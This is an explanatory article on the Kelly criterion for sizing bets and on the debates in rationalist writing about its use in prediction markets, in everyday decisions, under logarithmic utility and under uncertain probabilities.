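# The Kelly criterion in rationalist writing and prediction-market trading

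## The Kelly rule and its use for everyday decisions

The Kelly criterion is a rule for deciding how much to stake on a favourable bet. It tells the bettor what fraction of the bankroll, the total wealth available for betting, to stake so that the bankroll grows fastest over a long run of bets. Gamblers and investors use it, as do traders on prediction markets, where people buy and sell shares that pay out if a stated event happens. Writers on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and decision-making, and on the blogs around it have applied the rule to money, careers, friendships and the question of how far to trust one's own probabilities. J. L. Kelly derived it in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956) for a gambler who learns the results of games over an unreliable private wire while he can still bet at the original odds.

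### The formula

Two numbers describe a simple bet. One is p, the probability that the bettor gives to winning. The other is b, the net odds: the profit on each unit staked if the bet wins. A losing bet costs the whole stake. The Kelly fraction of the bankroll is

f = p − (1 − p)/b

and if f comes out at zero or below, the bettor should stay out. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, with even odds (b = 1), f is 0.6 − 0.4, or 20% of the bankroll.

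The derivation is short. A bettor with wealth W who stakes the fraction f ends up with W(1 + bf) after a win and W(1 − f) after a loss. The expected logarithm of wealth is therefore

log W + p log(1 + bf) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to f is zero, so pb/(1 + bf) = (1 − p)/(1 − f). Multiplying out leaves bf = bp − (1 − p), and dividing by b gives the rule.

The Kelly rule uses the logarithm of wealth because repeated bets multiply the bankroll, and the logarithm turns that multiplication into addition. Over many bets, the average change in the logarithm, which is the growth rate, settles at its expected value. Staking everything on each bet would give the highest expected wealth, but Kelly pointed out that a bettor who did this indefinitely would go broke with probability one. LessWrong writers disagree about whether using the rule also means valuing money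 logarithmically.

On a prediction market a share that pays 1 if the event happens costs m, and traders read m as the market's probability. The buyer puts up m to gain 1 − m, so b = (1 − m)/m, and substituting this into the rule gives

f = (p − m)/(1 − m).

*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) gives both forms. It also gives the stake for a trader who thinks the price is too high, which is (m − p)/m of the bankroll, bet on the event not happening.

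If a share is priced at 25% and a trader believes the true chance is 50%, the odds are 3 to 1 and f is 0.25/0.75, or one third of the bankroll. With $900, the trader spends $300 on 1,200 shares. The bankroll doubles to $1,800 if the event happens and falls to $600 if it doesn't. By the trader's probability, these outcomes are equally likely, and a long series of such bets would multiply the bankroll by about 1.15 per bet.

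Another method gives the same position. In *simple kelly betting in prediction markets* (2024), the LessWrong user jessicata imagines a trader who spends the entire bankroll on shares and only has to choose how to divide it between the outcomes. Expected log wealth is highest when the fraction of the money on each outcome equals that outcome's probability, whatever the prices are. In the example, the trader puts $450 on Yes, which buys 1,800 shares, and $450 on No, which buys 600 at 75 cents. The 600 matched pairs will pay $600 whichever outcome occurs, so they amount to cash, leaving the same 1,200 Yes shares. The price affects only how much of the money is really bet and how much is effectively held as cash.

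### When the full stake is right

Staking the whole fraction f is called full Kelly. In *The Kelly criterion* (2018), a reference post for LessWrong, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave eight conditions under which full Kelly is correct. They refer to the bettor's edge, which is the expected profit per unit staked, calculated from the bettor's own probability.

1. The bettor cares only about the long-term geometric growth of the bankroll.
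2. Losing the entire bankroll would be infinitely bad.
3. Fixed costs are not a concern.
4. Bets have no minimum or maximum size.
5. The future holds an unlimited number of bets with an edge.
6. The bettor has no way to add to the bankroll or draw on it except by betting.
7. The bettor can handle the swings.
8. The bettor knows the edge fully.

Mowshowitz judged that at least seven of these are almost never true. Most people would survive losing a bankroll, and many could refill it from wages, which is a reason to stake more than the formula gives. Nerves and uncertain probabilities are reasons to stake less. He gave the uncertain probabilities the most weight, so he considered a quarter to a half of the full amount a sane range. He still thought that a reasonable attempt at the rule, though it would be somewhat wrong, was better than ignoring it.

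### Betting on everything

In *Kelly Bet on Everything* (2020), an essay for his blog Putanumonit, Jacob Falkovich applied the Kelly rule outside gambling. He started from the claim that people value most good things on a logarithmic scale. Life satisfaction, he wrote, grows with the logarithm of money. A new friend is worth perhaps a tenth as much to someone with ten friends as to someone with one. Doubling a blog's readership is about equally hard, and equally valuable, at any size. He treated reputation as something to stake in the same way, and concluded that it makes sense to follow the Kelly rule for most things in life.

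Falkovich did not argue for the premise at length. It is easy to accept that each extra friend or dollar adds less than the last, but the logarithm is only one of many curves with that property.

One of his examples is a pay negotiation. When he quit a job, his employer immediately offered him a 30% raise to return. He estimated his worth to the firm, took the risk of asking for 50%, and got it. Another example is hosting parties. When he had few friends, he waited for invitations. Once he had many, he began hosting events to suit his own taste, including parties on controversial topics and naked retreats in the woods. Each event could have failed and lost him some of the goodwill that let him hold it, and he thought the gain from a success would be equally large.

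He applied the moral to his friends, complaining that those with the most savings and security were also the most averse to risk. They stayed for years in jobs they hated and credited their modest success to caution, when he thought it came from being much smarter than the people they grew up with. He thought that by refusing to bet on themselves, they would end up doing only 20% better than their most average peers.

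Applying the formula to these decisions requires a bankroll, odds and a stake that can vary. Parties fit fairly well. The host's bankroll is goodwill, and goodwill won at one party helps to fill the next. The odds are roughly even because success and failure matter about equally, and the host can vary the stake by starting with a dinner before attempting a retreat. But nobody can say whether a dull evening loses a host a twentieth of his goodwill or a third. Asking for a raise fits worse, because an employee either asks or doesn't, a few times in a career, and has no fraction to choose. Falkovich also counted having children as a bet, but that stake can't be varied either.

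Kelly wrote that his theory requires a gambler who can reinvest his profits and vary the size of his bets. He gave the example of a man whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. That man should maximise his expected winnings and bet the whole dollar every time. Many everyday gambles look more like this than like the case of Kelly's gambler with the private wire, who can reinvest what he wins.

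The bankroll is hard to define even when only money is at stake. One commenter on Putanumonit's original post argued that it should include future earnings. By this reasoning, a graduate with no savings who can get a job at Google has perhaps $5 million in future earnings, and so should bet $500,000, presumably borrowed, on a 55% chance to double it. Another commenter thought of life as many bankrolls that back each other up, so that a person can survive ruin in one of them. Savings cover the loss of a job, and friends with a spare couch cover the loss of savings. Someone replied that death or prison can wipe out every bankroll at once.

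*Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* (2026), a similar LessWrong post, shows how the Kelly stake for the same bet changes when the bettor counts future earnings as wealth. For a 75% chance of winning at even odds, the Kelly stake is half of present wealth. If the bettor also counts future earnings worth 20% of that wealth, the stake rises to 60%. If future earnings exceed present wealth, the bettor should stake all their present wealth.

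An edge is also harder to find than the essay suggests. A reader of Falkovich's post objected that for people stuck in poor jobs with few openings, the expected value of quitting may well be negative, and the Kelly stake is zero when the edge is negative, however large the bankroll. The 2026 post's author conceded, in reply to a commenter, that most people have no edge in financial markets, and recommended ordinary gambles such as hiring a tutor or asking for more money before accepting a job. These suggestions are sensible, but the author also noted that such bets usually come with a small, capped size, and a formula for choosing the size of a bet is of little use when the size is already settled.

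### The reviewers' objections

The essay's mathematics drew criticism in LessWrong's yearly review, in which users reassess older posts. Falkovich had told readers to stake a percentage of their bankroll equal to their edge, which he calculated as the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, so 55% minus 45% gave an edge of 10%. He noted in brackets that this example assumed equal amounts wagered and won. One reviewer pointed out that the rule holds only at even odds, and that the essay neither limited it to even odds nor showed that its examples had them. The correct rule is to stake enough that a win would add a percentage of the bankroll equal to the edge, which is the same as dividing the edge by the odds.

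The reviewer's test case was a share priced at 25% that the buyer thinks is worth 50%. Each dollar staked returns two dollars on average, so the edge is 100%, and a person who stakes the edge bets the whole bankroll instead of the third that the Kelly rule recommends. Falkovich's subtraction, taken literally, gives 50% minus 50%, or zero, so the person wouldn't bet.

Ben Lynn's *The Kelly Criterion* gives a less extreme comparison. An even-odds bet on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time has an edge of 20%. A 5 to 1 bet on a loaded die that shows a six one time in five has the same edge. The Kelly stake is 20% of wealth on the coin and 4% on the die. If someone staked 20% on the die, their bankroll would shrink by about 4% a roll over the long run, despite the favourable odds.

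Falkovich replied that he normally uses "edge" to cover the payout as well as the probabilities, and that this was the intuitive meaning. To avoid cluttering the explanation, he added a link to the exact formula, and he offered to make further edits if the essay's selection depended on them. This fixes his definition but not the rule, because when the properly computed edge is 100%, staking one's edge still means staking everything. The reviewer then suggested the corrected wording again.

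Falkovich also makes a mistake in the essay's test for whether a person values money logarithmically. He wrote that someone with $1,000 who would risk no more than $750 for an equal chance to win $3,000 is logarithmic in dollars and should bet the Kelly amount. He is right that this person is logarithmic, because the bet either divides their money by four, to $250, or multiplies it by four, to $4,000, which leaves the expected logarithm unchanged. But $750 is the stake at which a logarithmic bettor is indifferent between betting and walking away. At odds of 4 to 1, the Kelly stake is 0.5 − 0.5/4 of the bankroll, or $375. Over a long series, betting that fraction grows the bankroll by a factor of 1.25 per bet, while betting three quarters of it each time produces no growth.

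For most of the choices in the essay, the point of indifference is the more useful number, because everyday bets usually come in a fixed size. It also lends some support to Falkovich's complaint about his friends. A logarithmic bettor offered a coin toss that loses $750 on tails and pays $1,000 on heads should refuse it with less than $3,000 and accept it with more. By this standard, people whose savings have grown tenfold are too cautious if they still refuse every bet they refused when they were poor, provided that the bets are favourable.

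The other main review came from the LessWrong user Raemon, who thought the essay could have been written without any mathematics, as simple advice to be less risk averse. Raemon suspected that for most readers the mathematics served as "a vague tribal signifier that you can trust the post", but still saw value in tying rules of thumb to exact laws and wanted a version that worked through a couple of the examples.

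If Falkovich's old salary is set at 100, the employer offered a raise to 130 and he demanded 150. Suppose a refusal would have ended the talks and left him to find another job at 100. Someone who values each dollar equally should then make the demand if the chance of a yes is above 60%, while someone who values salary logarithmically needs a chance of about 65%. If the employer would instead have kept its offer of 130 open, asking risked nothing and any chance of a yes was enough. The logarithm moves the threshold by five percentage points, while a guess about how the employer would react to a bold request can move it from 65% to zero.

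## Whether the rule depends on valuing money logarithmically

Kelly wrote in 1956 that his use of the logarithm had nothing to do with the value a gambler places on money. The economist Paul Samuelson objected in the 1970s that people who don't value money logarithmically have no reason to follow the rule. LessWrong users debated the same question in February and March 2021.

The debate began with SimonM's *Kelly isn’t (just) about logarithmic utility*, which stressed in its opening lines that Kelly is about repeated bets. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and under standard decision theory people should maximise its probability-weighted average. SimonM added "(just)" to the title after a commenter noticed that the post also accepts that Kelly maximises logarithmic utility. Abram Demski replied on 1 March 2021 with *Kelly *is* (just) about logarithmic utility*, arguing that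 any sound case for the Kelly rule must assume somewhere that the bettor's utility is logarithmic in money.

SimonM started with the example of a stock that rises 50% or falls 40% each day with equal chance. It gains 5% a day on average, but a rise and a fall together turn $100 into $90, so anyone who keeps all their money in it will almost certainly lose most of it. Someone who keeps a tenth of their wealth in the stock gains 5% or loses 4% each day, and one day of each turns $100 into $100.80. On this view, the problem is the size of the stake, and Kelly is one way to choose it.

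John Wentworth, another LessWrong writer, replied that besides being repeated, the bets have to be independent and their returns have to multiply. Many high-frequency traders exploit opportunities of limited size, so having twice as much money would not let them bet twice as much. Their returns add instead of multiplying, so the Kelly rule isn't optimal for them. SimonM later told readers that Wentworth's comment was a better summary than the post.

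### Repeated bets and typical outcomes

Demski tested the arguments on a game in which a player starts with $100 and bets on 100 flips of a fair coin. Heads triples the stake and tails loses it, so the net odds are 2 to 1 and the Kelly stake is a quarter of the bankroll.

| Share staked on each flip | Wealth after 50 heads and 50 tails | Average over all possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | about $36,100 | about $13 million |
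| A half | $100 | about $490 billion |
| Everything | $0 | about $41 quintillion |

The player who stakes everything on every flip has the highest average payoff but ends with nothing unless all 100 flips land heads, and the chance of all heads is about one in 10^30.

Demski showed that maximising average money on each bet also maximises it over a series of independent bets. This refutes a common defence of Kelly, that maximising average money is right for a single bet but wrong for a series. When bets are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, so a player who wants the highest average after 100 flips gets it by maximising the average on each flip. Garrett Baker doubted this and tried to refute it by working backwards from the last round of a game, but reports proving it instead in *When and why should you use the Kelly criterion?* If utility is linear,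 meaning that every dollar counts equally, the player should bet the maximum in every finite game. *A non logarithmic argument for Kelly* answered Demski's challenge with the same coin and linear utility, but needed infinitely many rounds.

Wentworth gave a better version of the argument, pointing out that over a long series the Kelly rule maximises median wealth and any other fixed percentile. Demski accepted the mathematics but objected that it quietly replaces the average with the typical outcome. In his game, 51 heads and 49 heads are almost as likely as 50. A player who stakes half ends with $400 after 51 heads and $25 after 49, an average of $212.50, although the calculation for 50 heads shows no gain. More flips bring the share of heads closer to one half, but the number of heads still deviates from half the total, and for this player each extra head in place of a tail quadruples the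 result.

Demski also thought the median was a terrible guide in general, because a person who maximises it doesn't care how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are. Maximising a low percentile instead doesn't help much. If a task carries an unavoidable 10% chance of total failure, someone who looks only at the second percentile sees no difference between the options.

The LessWrong user philh found the property more attractive. In *On Kelly and altruism*, philh wrote that, given enough time, the Kelly bettor is almost certain to be richer than someone who sized the same bets differently, and is ahead at every percentile. Over 100 flips this is nearly true. The player who stakes half finishes ahead of the one who stakes a quarter only with 59 or more heads, which happens about 4% of the time. Those lucky runs account for almost all of the $490 billion average, and how much weight they deserve depends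 on the bettor's utility function.

### Averages over time

SimonM took the stock example from Ole Peters, who developed ergodicity economics. Peters objects to averaging over possible outcomes. He argues that this average suits an insurance company, which holds thousands of policies at once, but that an individual lives through outcomes one after another and should average over time. Because wealth can grow without limit, it has no stable time average, so Peters averages its growth from one round to the next. The Kelly stake maximizes that average.

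Demski called this ad hoc. Measuring growth by ratios already takes the logarithm, so the choice of what to average replaces the earlier choice of utility function. Peters also has to treat a person's situation as a game that goes on forever, because a real player eventually dies and loses all the money, which makes the true time average useless.

He still thought Peters was working on a real problem. In the comments on SimonM's post, Demski admitted that a person who maximises average money would go broke very quickly, and that a decision theory which approves of this looks wrong. Wentworth suggested that the logarithm might be less arbitrary than it seems. If bettors don't care about the order of their bets, their preferences can be written as some function of a sum with one term for each bet, and taking logarithms gives such a sum. But the function can be anything. A player who cares only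 about average money is also indifferent to the order of heads and tails, so this indifference alone doesn't favour Kelly. Wentworth said he didn't yet see the full argument.

### Whether a long series makes other utilities logarithmic

Before reading SimonM's post, Demski had believed a subtler argument, that the prospect of later bets changes what money is worth now. Suppose a man needs $5 for the bus and nothing else matters to him. Ordinarily, $2.50 is useless to him, but if someone at the stop offers a fair double-or-nothing bet, it becomes half as good as $5. Similarly, a long series of future bets might bring almost any cautious person's valuation of money closer to logarithmic, in which case a trader who plans to retire in thirty years should follow Kelly today whatever the money is for.

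SimonM's post cited a result that contradicts this, from Jan Mossin's *Optimal Multiperiod Portfolio Policies* (1968). Mossin showed that people with certain utility functions can treat each bet as if it were the last, because future bets don't change their best choice now. These functions include the logarithm and power functions such as the square root of wealth.

In Demski's game, a player whose utility is the square root of wealth should stake 50% of their money on every flip. A more cautious player, whose utility is minus one divided by wealth, should stake about 12%. Neither percentage depends on how many flips remain, so neither moves towards the Kelly stake of 25% as the game gets longer.

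Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2025) explain why in *The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Larry Samuelson, not Paul). Over a long horizon, the share of heads will almost certainly be close to one half, but only players with logarithmic utility bet according to these typical runs. Players with a power utility are swayed by the rare runs in which the share is different, because so much utility is at stake in them. They bet as a Kelly bettor would if the coin were weighted differently. That coin would land heads two thirds of the time for the square-root player and 41% of the time for the cautious player. A fair coin lands heads at least two thirds of the time in only about one in 2,300 runs of 100 flips.

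A weaker form of the convergence argument holds. *Why Bet Kelly?* considers someone who values each dollar equally up to a cap and places no value on money beyond it, as when there are only so many lives to save. Working backwards through a long series of favourable bets shows that the value of starting money rises steeply from zero and then flattens, much like a logarithm. The match is approximate because this curve has a floor and a ceiling and the logarithm has neither. According to the post, the best bet may be significantly larger or smaller than the Kelly bet. The argument still applies to a common situation, in which a person has modest wealth, many bets to come and a limit to what more money can do.

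### Rivals and deadlines

One of SimonM's arguments was that no other strategy can finish ahead of Kelly more than half the time. This seemed right to Demski, and it didn't seem to rely on a hidden assumption of logarithmic utility. People enjoy being richer than those around them, and someone who bets for that reason could follow the rule without valuing money logarithmically.

The limit of one half does not always hold. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a rival can copy the Kelly bettor until the last flip, then bet a little more on heads and finish slightly ahead 60% of the time. But a rival who keeps staking a different fraction falls behind with a probability that approaches one. Demski had also heard that Kelly bettors come to dominate a market through something like natural selection. He had looked briefly at a paper on relative wealth, and its conclusion seemed to be that they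 sometimes do.

A commenter on Demski's post gave another argument for the rule. Suppose a player wants to reach a distant sum as soon as possible and dislikes each day of waiting equally. Money grows roughly exponentially under any good strategy, so the waiting time depends on the logarithm of the target divided by the starting sum, and the Kelly rule makes it shortest. The logarithm comes from the goal, not from an assumption about how much the player enjoys money. The commenter admitted that the goal isn't very realistic. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, Ziemba (2016) lists speed to a large target and the high median among the rule's good properties. Among the bad ones, he lists the extremely large stakes it calls for when a short-term bet is very favourable.

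### What Demski kept

Demski set out to show that the arguments for Kelly rely on logarithmic utility, and found that most of them were not very good. He gave up the convergence argument and decided that maximising the median was a poor principle even here. His one remaining reason to use the rule was that people seem to value money roughly logarithmically, for which he cited research by Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers on income and well-being. On that basis he called Kelly "a decent rule of thumb".

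He also thought the usual derivations could give people indirect evidence about their own preferences. People who find the Kelly bettor sensible and the player who stakes everything mad learn that their preferences are closer to logarithmic than to linear. This is reasonable, but it doesn't single out the logarithm. The players who stake 12% and 50% in Demski's game aren't obviously mad either, though one stakes about four times as much as the other.

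SimonM, who accepted a similar position, replied that he had not been trying to prove the rule. He thought that few people know their utility function, but that those who don't can still know they want to bet in a way they could repeat without risking ruin. Demski came to agree.

### Money for other people

If the right stake depends on what money is worth to the bettor, some people should bet more than the Kelly rule recommends. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, claimed to be one of them. In a Twitter thread quoted by philh, Bankman-Fried imagined having $100,000 and being offered a one-time bet with a 10% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. The Kelly stake would be about $10,000. He said he would risk something like $50,000, because his utility was "closer to linear".

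His reason was that he gave his spare money away. He wouldn't care about buying 10,000 new cars, but malaria kills 400,000 people a year, and at about $5,000 to save each life, preventing those deaths could use $2 billion annually. He put the scale of the world's problems in the trillions. If someone's own wealth is only thousands or millions of dollars, maximising the expected logarithm of that wealth plus a trillion dollars is almost exactly the same as maximising expected wealth. He held back half of the $100,000 because a donor who loses everything can't bet again or fund good opportunities that come later.

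Extra money plausibly becomes less valuable the more someone has. *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* discusses a choice between a certain $1 billion and a gamble worth $1.5 billion on average that has a 90% chance of paying nothing. Someone spending the money on themselves should take the certain billion, since they will soon run out of useful things to buy. A donor runs out of useful things to fund much more slowly.

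Philh thought that Bankman-Fried used the wrong number in his calculation. If donors want the total given to charity to grow as the Kelly criterion prescribes, the relevant bankroll is the pool of money they hold together, not the size of the world's problems. A small donor can then bet very aggressively, but should bet less aggressively once their money makes up a large share of the pool.

For a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the stake, the Kelly amount is 2% of the bankroll. A donor who holds 2% of the pool or less can stake everything, if the others aren't making the same bet. A donor who holds half of the pool should stake only 4% of their own money, even if the problems would take trillions to solve. Philh was not very confident of this part of the argument, and accepted a commenter's point that a donor should also ask what the other side would have done with the money.

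Bankman-Fried took the same attitude to much larger stakes. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything, and whether he would keep playing. Bankman-Fried wanted to assume that the two Earths couldn't interact, because otherwise the second might not double the value. Cowen suggested that repeated play would end in nonexistence, but Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

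Ten rounds would give about a 1 in 840 chance of 1,024 Earths and otherwise leave none. The average is 1.22 Earths, so someone who is risk-neutral about total welfare should play. But the argument from small donors doesn't support playing, because the player is staking the whole pool.

Elm Wealth's *A Missing Piece of the SBF Puzzle* (2022), published after FTX collapsed, called near-zero risk aversion a valid personal choice, but said its writers had never met anyone who made important financial decisions that way. Constantin's *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* says FTX's other leaders shared Bankman-Fried's belief that altruists should bet more than Kelly recommends. In March 2024, Judge Kaplan described Bankman-Fried as a man willing to flip a coin for the survival of life on earth, as Cowen reported in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024). Kaplan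 added that the money Bankman-Fried's trading firm had spent was not his to use. Linear utility may justify large bets with one's own donations, but it doesn't entitle anyone to use customers' deposits.

### Future earnings

The other argument for betting more does not depend on altruism. *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* starts from utility, as Demski does, but argues that using the logarithm of present wealth as utility is far too cautious for most of its readers. Its example is a coin game with a 75% chance of winning at even money, where counting future earnings raises the stake from half of present wealth to 60% or even all of it.

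The post's author gave commenters another comparison, between having $10,000 for certain and a coin flip that leaves a person with either $100 or $1 million. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of present wealth is indifferent, because each outcome is a factor of 100 away from $10,000. Someone with a good salary ahead should much prefer the flip, since having only $100 would be temporary.

One commenter wanted to keep the logarithm but add expected future income to wealth before applying the rule, which the author accepted as an equivalent description. Another commenter doubted that any smooth curve fits, because the value of money jumps at sums that change a life, such as enough to stop living paycheck to paycheck or enough to retire.

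A third complained that anyone who consistently bets well above Kelly will almost surely end up poor, however high their expected utility. The author answered, much as Demski had, that choosing to maximise the growth rate is the same as declaring logarithmic utility, and that a person with some other utility has no reason to choose it.

The objection about liquidity is harder to dismiss, because future wages soften a loss but nobody can bet them before they arrive. A commenter guessed that the author was young and could move back in with his parents, and said he would be less cavalier if he were betting the value of his future work. The author, who is 33 and has two children, agreed that he wouldn't bet everything in that case.

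The best stake on one bet can depend on whether another will follow. Suppose a player's future earnings are worth as much as his present wealth, and he values the total logarithmically. If he can play the coin game only once, he should stake all his cash. If he can play again tomorrow, before any wages come in, his best first stake is 80%, because losing all his cash would force him to sit out the second game. A long run of good bets would be a reason to keep more cash back from the first.

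The author did not recommend any of this for prediction markets. He warned that a busy market is a negative-sum game against competent opponents, and that most people who think they have an edge in one have a negative edge. He suspected that ordinary risk aversion helps them by offsetting their overconfidence. He thought even young people with a safety net should usually stay out unless they found an absurdly good opportunity.

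## Betting less than the rule says when the probability is uncertain

The Kelly formula treats the bettor's probability as correct, so a bettor who overrates the chance of winning stakes too much. Suppose a bet at even odds has a true chance of 60%. A bettor who knows this stakes 20% of the bankroll, which then grows by about 2% a bet over the long run. A bettor who believes the chance is 70% stakes 40%, and the bankroll shrinks by about 0.2% a bet even though the odds are favourable. A bettor who underrates the chance at 50% does slightly better, by staking nothing and breaking even.

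Staking half of the full Kelly amount, known as half Kelly, protects against this. The overconfident bettor now stakes 20%, which is the right amount. The bettor who had the right probability stakes only 10%, but still gets about three quarters of the best growth rate.

### How much to shrink the stake

SimonM's *Never Go Full Kelly* offers rules of thumb for choosing the fraction. One comes from Baker and McHale (2013), in *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty*, who study sports betting. In their set-up an event has a fixed true chance, and the bettor's estimates of it scatter around the truth. The bettor always stakes the same share k of the Kelly amount for whatever the estimate turns out to be. The growth rate, averaged over all the possible estimates, is highest when k is below one. In SimonM's version, the rule is roughly

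k = 1 − 1/(1 + SR²)

where SR is the bettor's edge divided by the standard deviation of the estimated edge. On a prediction market this is the gap between the bettor's probability and the price, divided by the standard deviation of the probability estimate.

The rule follows from a short calculation at even odds. If the true edge is e, the Kelly stake is also e, and staking a small fraction f gives a growth rate of about ef − f²/2. If the bettor's estimates of the edge average e with standard deviation s, staking k times the estimate gives an average growth rate of about ke² − k²(e² + s²)/2. This is highest when k = e²/(e² + s²), which is the rule above with SR = e/s.

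For a true chance of 70% at even odds, a standard deviation of 20 percentage points gives an SR of 1 and a k of 50%. A standard deviation of 5 points gives an SR of 4 and a k of 94%. Morse recomputed the exact curves in *Fractional Kelly* and got nearly the same answers. A real bettor doesn't know the true edge and has to put an estimate into the formula, but Baker and McHale still found that shrunken stakes did better than full Kelly, both in simulations and on tennis betting data.

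*Why fractional Kelly?* (2023) reports simulations that seem to contradict this. With the same 70% chance at even odds, a standard deviation of 20 points lowers the best stake only from 40% of the bankroll to 36%, whereas the formula would halve it. In these simulations, the true chance varies around the bettor's 70% from one bet to the next, so the bettor is right on average. For a single bet, a chance drawn from a spread centred on 70% is equivalent to a 70% chance, so in theory the best stake shouldn't change at all. (The small drop probably comes from capping the chance at 100% and from the limited number of runs.) In Baker and McHale's set-up, the estimate varies around the true chance instead, so the bettor stakes most when the estimate is too high.

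The mathematician Edward Thorp, whom the same post cites, thought the main reason to use fractional Kelly was that people generally overestimate their chance of winning. The simulations fit that view, since uncertainty spread symmetrically around the bettor's estimate is nearly harmless, but an estimate that is too high when the bettor wants to bet can be ruinous.

### Averaging with the market

SimonM's other rule for choosing the fraction is that the bettor should move their probability some way towards the market price before staking anything, because other traders probably know something that the bettor doesn't. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention an online contest called ProbabilitySports, in which the plain average of all the forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants.

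They also prove that moving towards the price is the same thing as fractional Kelly. Let p be the bettor's own probability, m the price and λ the share of the Kelly amount that the bettor stakes. Define a blended probability

p′ = λp + (1 − λ)m.

Subtracting m from both sides gives p′ − m = λ(p − m), and dividing by 1 − m gives

(p′ − m)/(1 − m) = λ(p − m)/(1 − m).

The left side is the full Kelly stake for someone who puts the probability at p′, and the right side is the fraction λ of the Kelly stake for someone who puts it at p. For example, at a price of 20%, a trader who puts the probability at 50% has a full Kelly stake of 0.3/0.8, or 37.5% of the bankroll, and a half Kelly stake of 18.75%. A trader who puts it at 35%, halfway between the price and 50%, has a full Kelly stake of 0.15/0.8, which is also 18.75%.

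If the blend is right and the true chance is 35%, staking 18.75% of the bankroll each time makes it grow by about 6% a bet, while staking 37.5% makes it grow by only 1.5%.

On this reading, λ measures how much the bettor knows compared with the market. SimonM suggests half Kelly for someone who knows as much as the market but different things, and a third for someone whose information is half as important. In a simple model, the bettor's and the market's estimates each have a normally distributed error, and the weight on the bettor's estimate is the market's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. Baker and McHale's rule gives the same number, because the gap between the event's true probability and the price is the market's error, so SR² is typically the market's error variance divided by the bettor's.

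SimonM quotes an example from Mowshowitz. If the election forecasters at FiveThirtyEight gave a candidate a 90% chance of winning and the market gave 62%, Mowshowitz would put the chance at around 80%. Full Kelly would stake 74% of the bankroll at 90% and 47% at 80%, so Mowshowitz was prepared to bet about 64% of the full Kelly stake implied by the forecasters' model.

This answers an objection to Kelly from Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold. He imagined two markets priced at 20%, one on a coin toss and one on which party will win the presidency, with his own probability at 50% for both. Kelly recommends the same stake on each, although he is sure about the coin and unsure about the election. Will Howard, who was building a Kelly calculator for Manifold, replied that someone with no view on a market priced at 20% doesn't bet, and so must be accepting the market's 20% rather than assuming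 50%. Someone with a weak view falls in between. For the coin, Chen's considered probability is 50% and he should stake 37.5% of his bankroll. For the election, if he trusts the market as much as himself, it is 35% and he should stake half as much.

The Kelly criterion allows for how sure the bettor is, provided that the bettor takes this into account when choosing the probability. Howard conceded that people who skip this step will bet too much if they follow the formula.

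*The Axiomatic Trader* (2026), which is about designing investment systems, points out that betting a fraction of Kelly on a raw estimate equals betting full Kelly on the corrected estimate, so a trader who corrects the estimate and also cuts the stake has shrunk the bet twice. This is safer but gives up growth. SimonM's closing advice, to adjust the probability for what the market knows and then adjust the fraction for one's remaining uncertainty, risks this. The trading agent in *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) does too, because it bets a quarter of Kelly to allow for its probability being only an estimate, though one of its two forecasting modules has already mixed in the market's prices.

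### Calibration and information

Demski was not convinced that uncertainty about a probability was a reason to bet less. In the comments on SimonM's post, he described a bettor who values money logarithmically and whose best estimate of the chance is p. Because p already accounts for any doubts about the model behind it, betting full Kelly maximises the bettor's expected utility. If events given a 70% chance happen only 60% of the time, the bettor can adjust later estimates. Once the probabilities are calibrated, so that events happen as often as predicted, the usual long-run argument for Kelly applies.

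Demski thought that Baker and McHale's calculation took a "God's-eye view" because it fixes the true probability and compares how various estimates would do, while a bettor has only the estimate. Full Kelly seemed too high to him as well, but he didn't think their argument explained why.

SimonM answered that the argument had assumed calibration from the start, and that being calibrated isn't the same as being right. A forecaster who says 50% about every match can be perfectly calibrated and still shouldn't bet. Demski replied that this forecaster shouldn't bet because the other side knows more. He saw that as a reason to defer to the market, unrelated to uncertainty about one's own probability.

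Suppose that the home team wins half the matches in a league, and a forecaster gives every home team a 50% chance. The market prices the home team at 30% in half the matches and at 70% in the other half, and both prices are accurate. With full Kelly, the forecaster stakes 29% of the bankroll on whichever team is priced at 30%. Only 30% of these bets win, so the bankroll shrinks by about 8% a bet.

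The forecaster's record would look perfectly calibrated, because half of the events given 50% do happen, but the forecaster would win only 30% of the bets after giving each a 50% chance. Demski's argument therefore needs probabilities that stay calibrated after the bettor has seen the price, which is a stronger condition than ordinary calibration. A forecaster who meets it changes the 50% estimates to 30% and 70% and stops betting, so the stake needs no separate correction.

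SimonM was right that an ordinary calibration record can't show whether to bet less than full Kelly. If the matches were coin tosses and the prices of 30% and 70% were noise, the forecaster would have the same record, and full Kelly would be correct.

### Kelly bet or update

In an earlier post, *Kelly Bet or Update?*, Demski had criticized people who bet too little. Some LessWrong users hold that two people who disagree should either bet or update, which means revising their probabilities until they agree. In practice the bets are small. Demski proposed that people bet the Kelly amount or update. Anyone who refuses to bet that much has to admit that their probability isn't what they said it was, or explain why their utility is far from logarithmic.

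He first argued that doubt about one's model couldn't justify fractional Kelly. His example was a bettor who is 90% confident in a mathematical model of horse races and allows for the worst case by multiplying every chance of winning by 0.9. At even odds, this turns a 55% chance into 49.5%, so the bettor declines the bet, whereas fractional Kelly would only make it smaller. A commenter, Liam Donovan, pointed out that the horse could still win if the model is wrong, and the sensible fallback is the market's probability. Giving the market's 50% a weight of 10% turns 55% into 54.5%, and the stake falls from 10% of the bankroll to 9%, which is 90% of Kelly.

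Demski accepted the correction. Someone who bets a quarter of Kelly acts as if their own view deserves only 25% of the weight, so he asked himself whether he really trusted his own view that little or was just afraid of losing.

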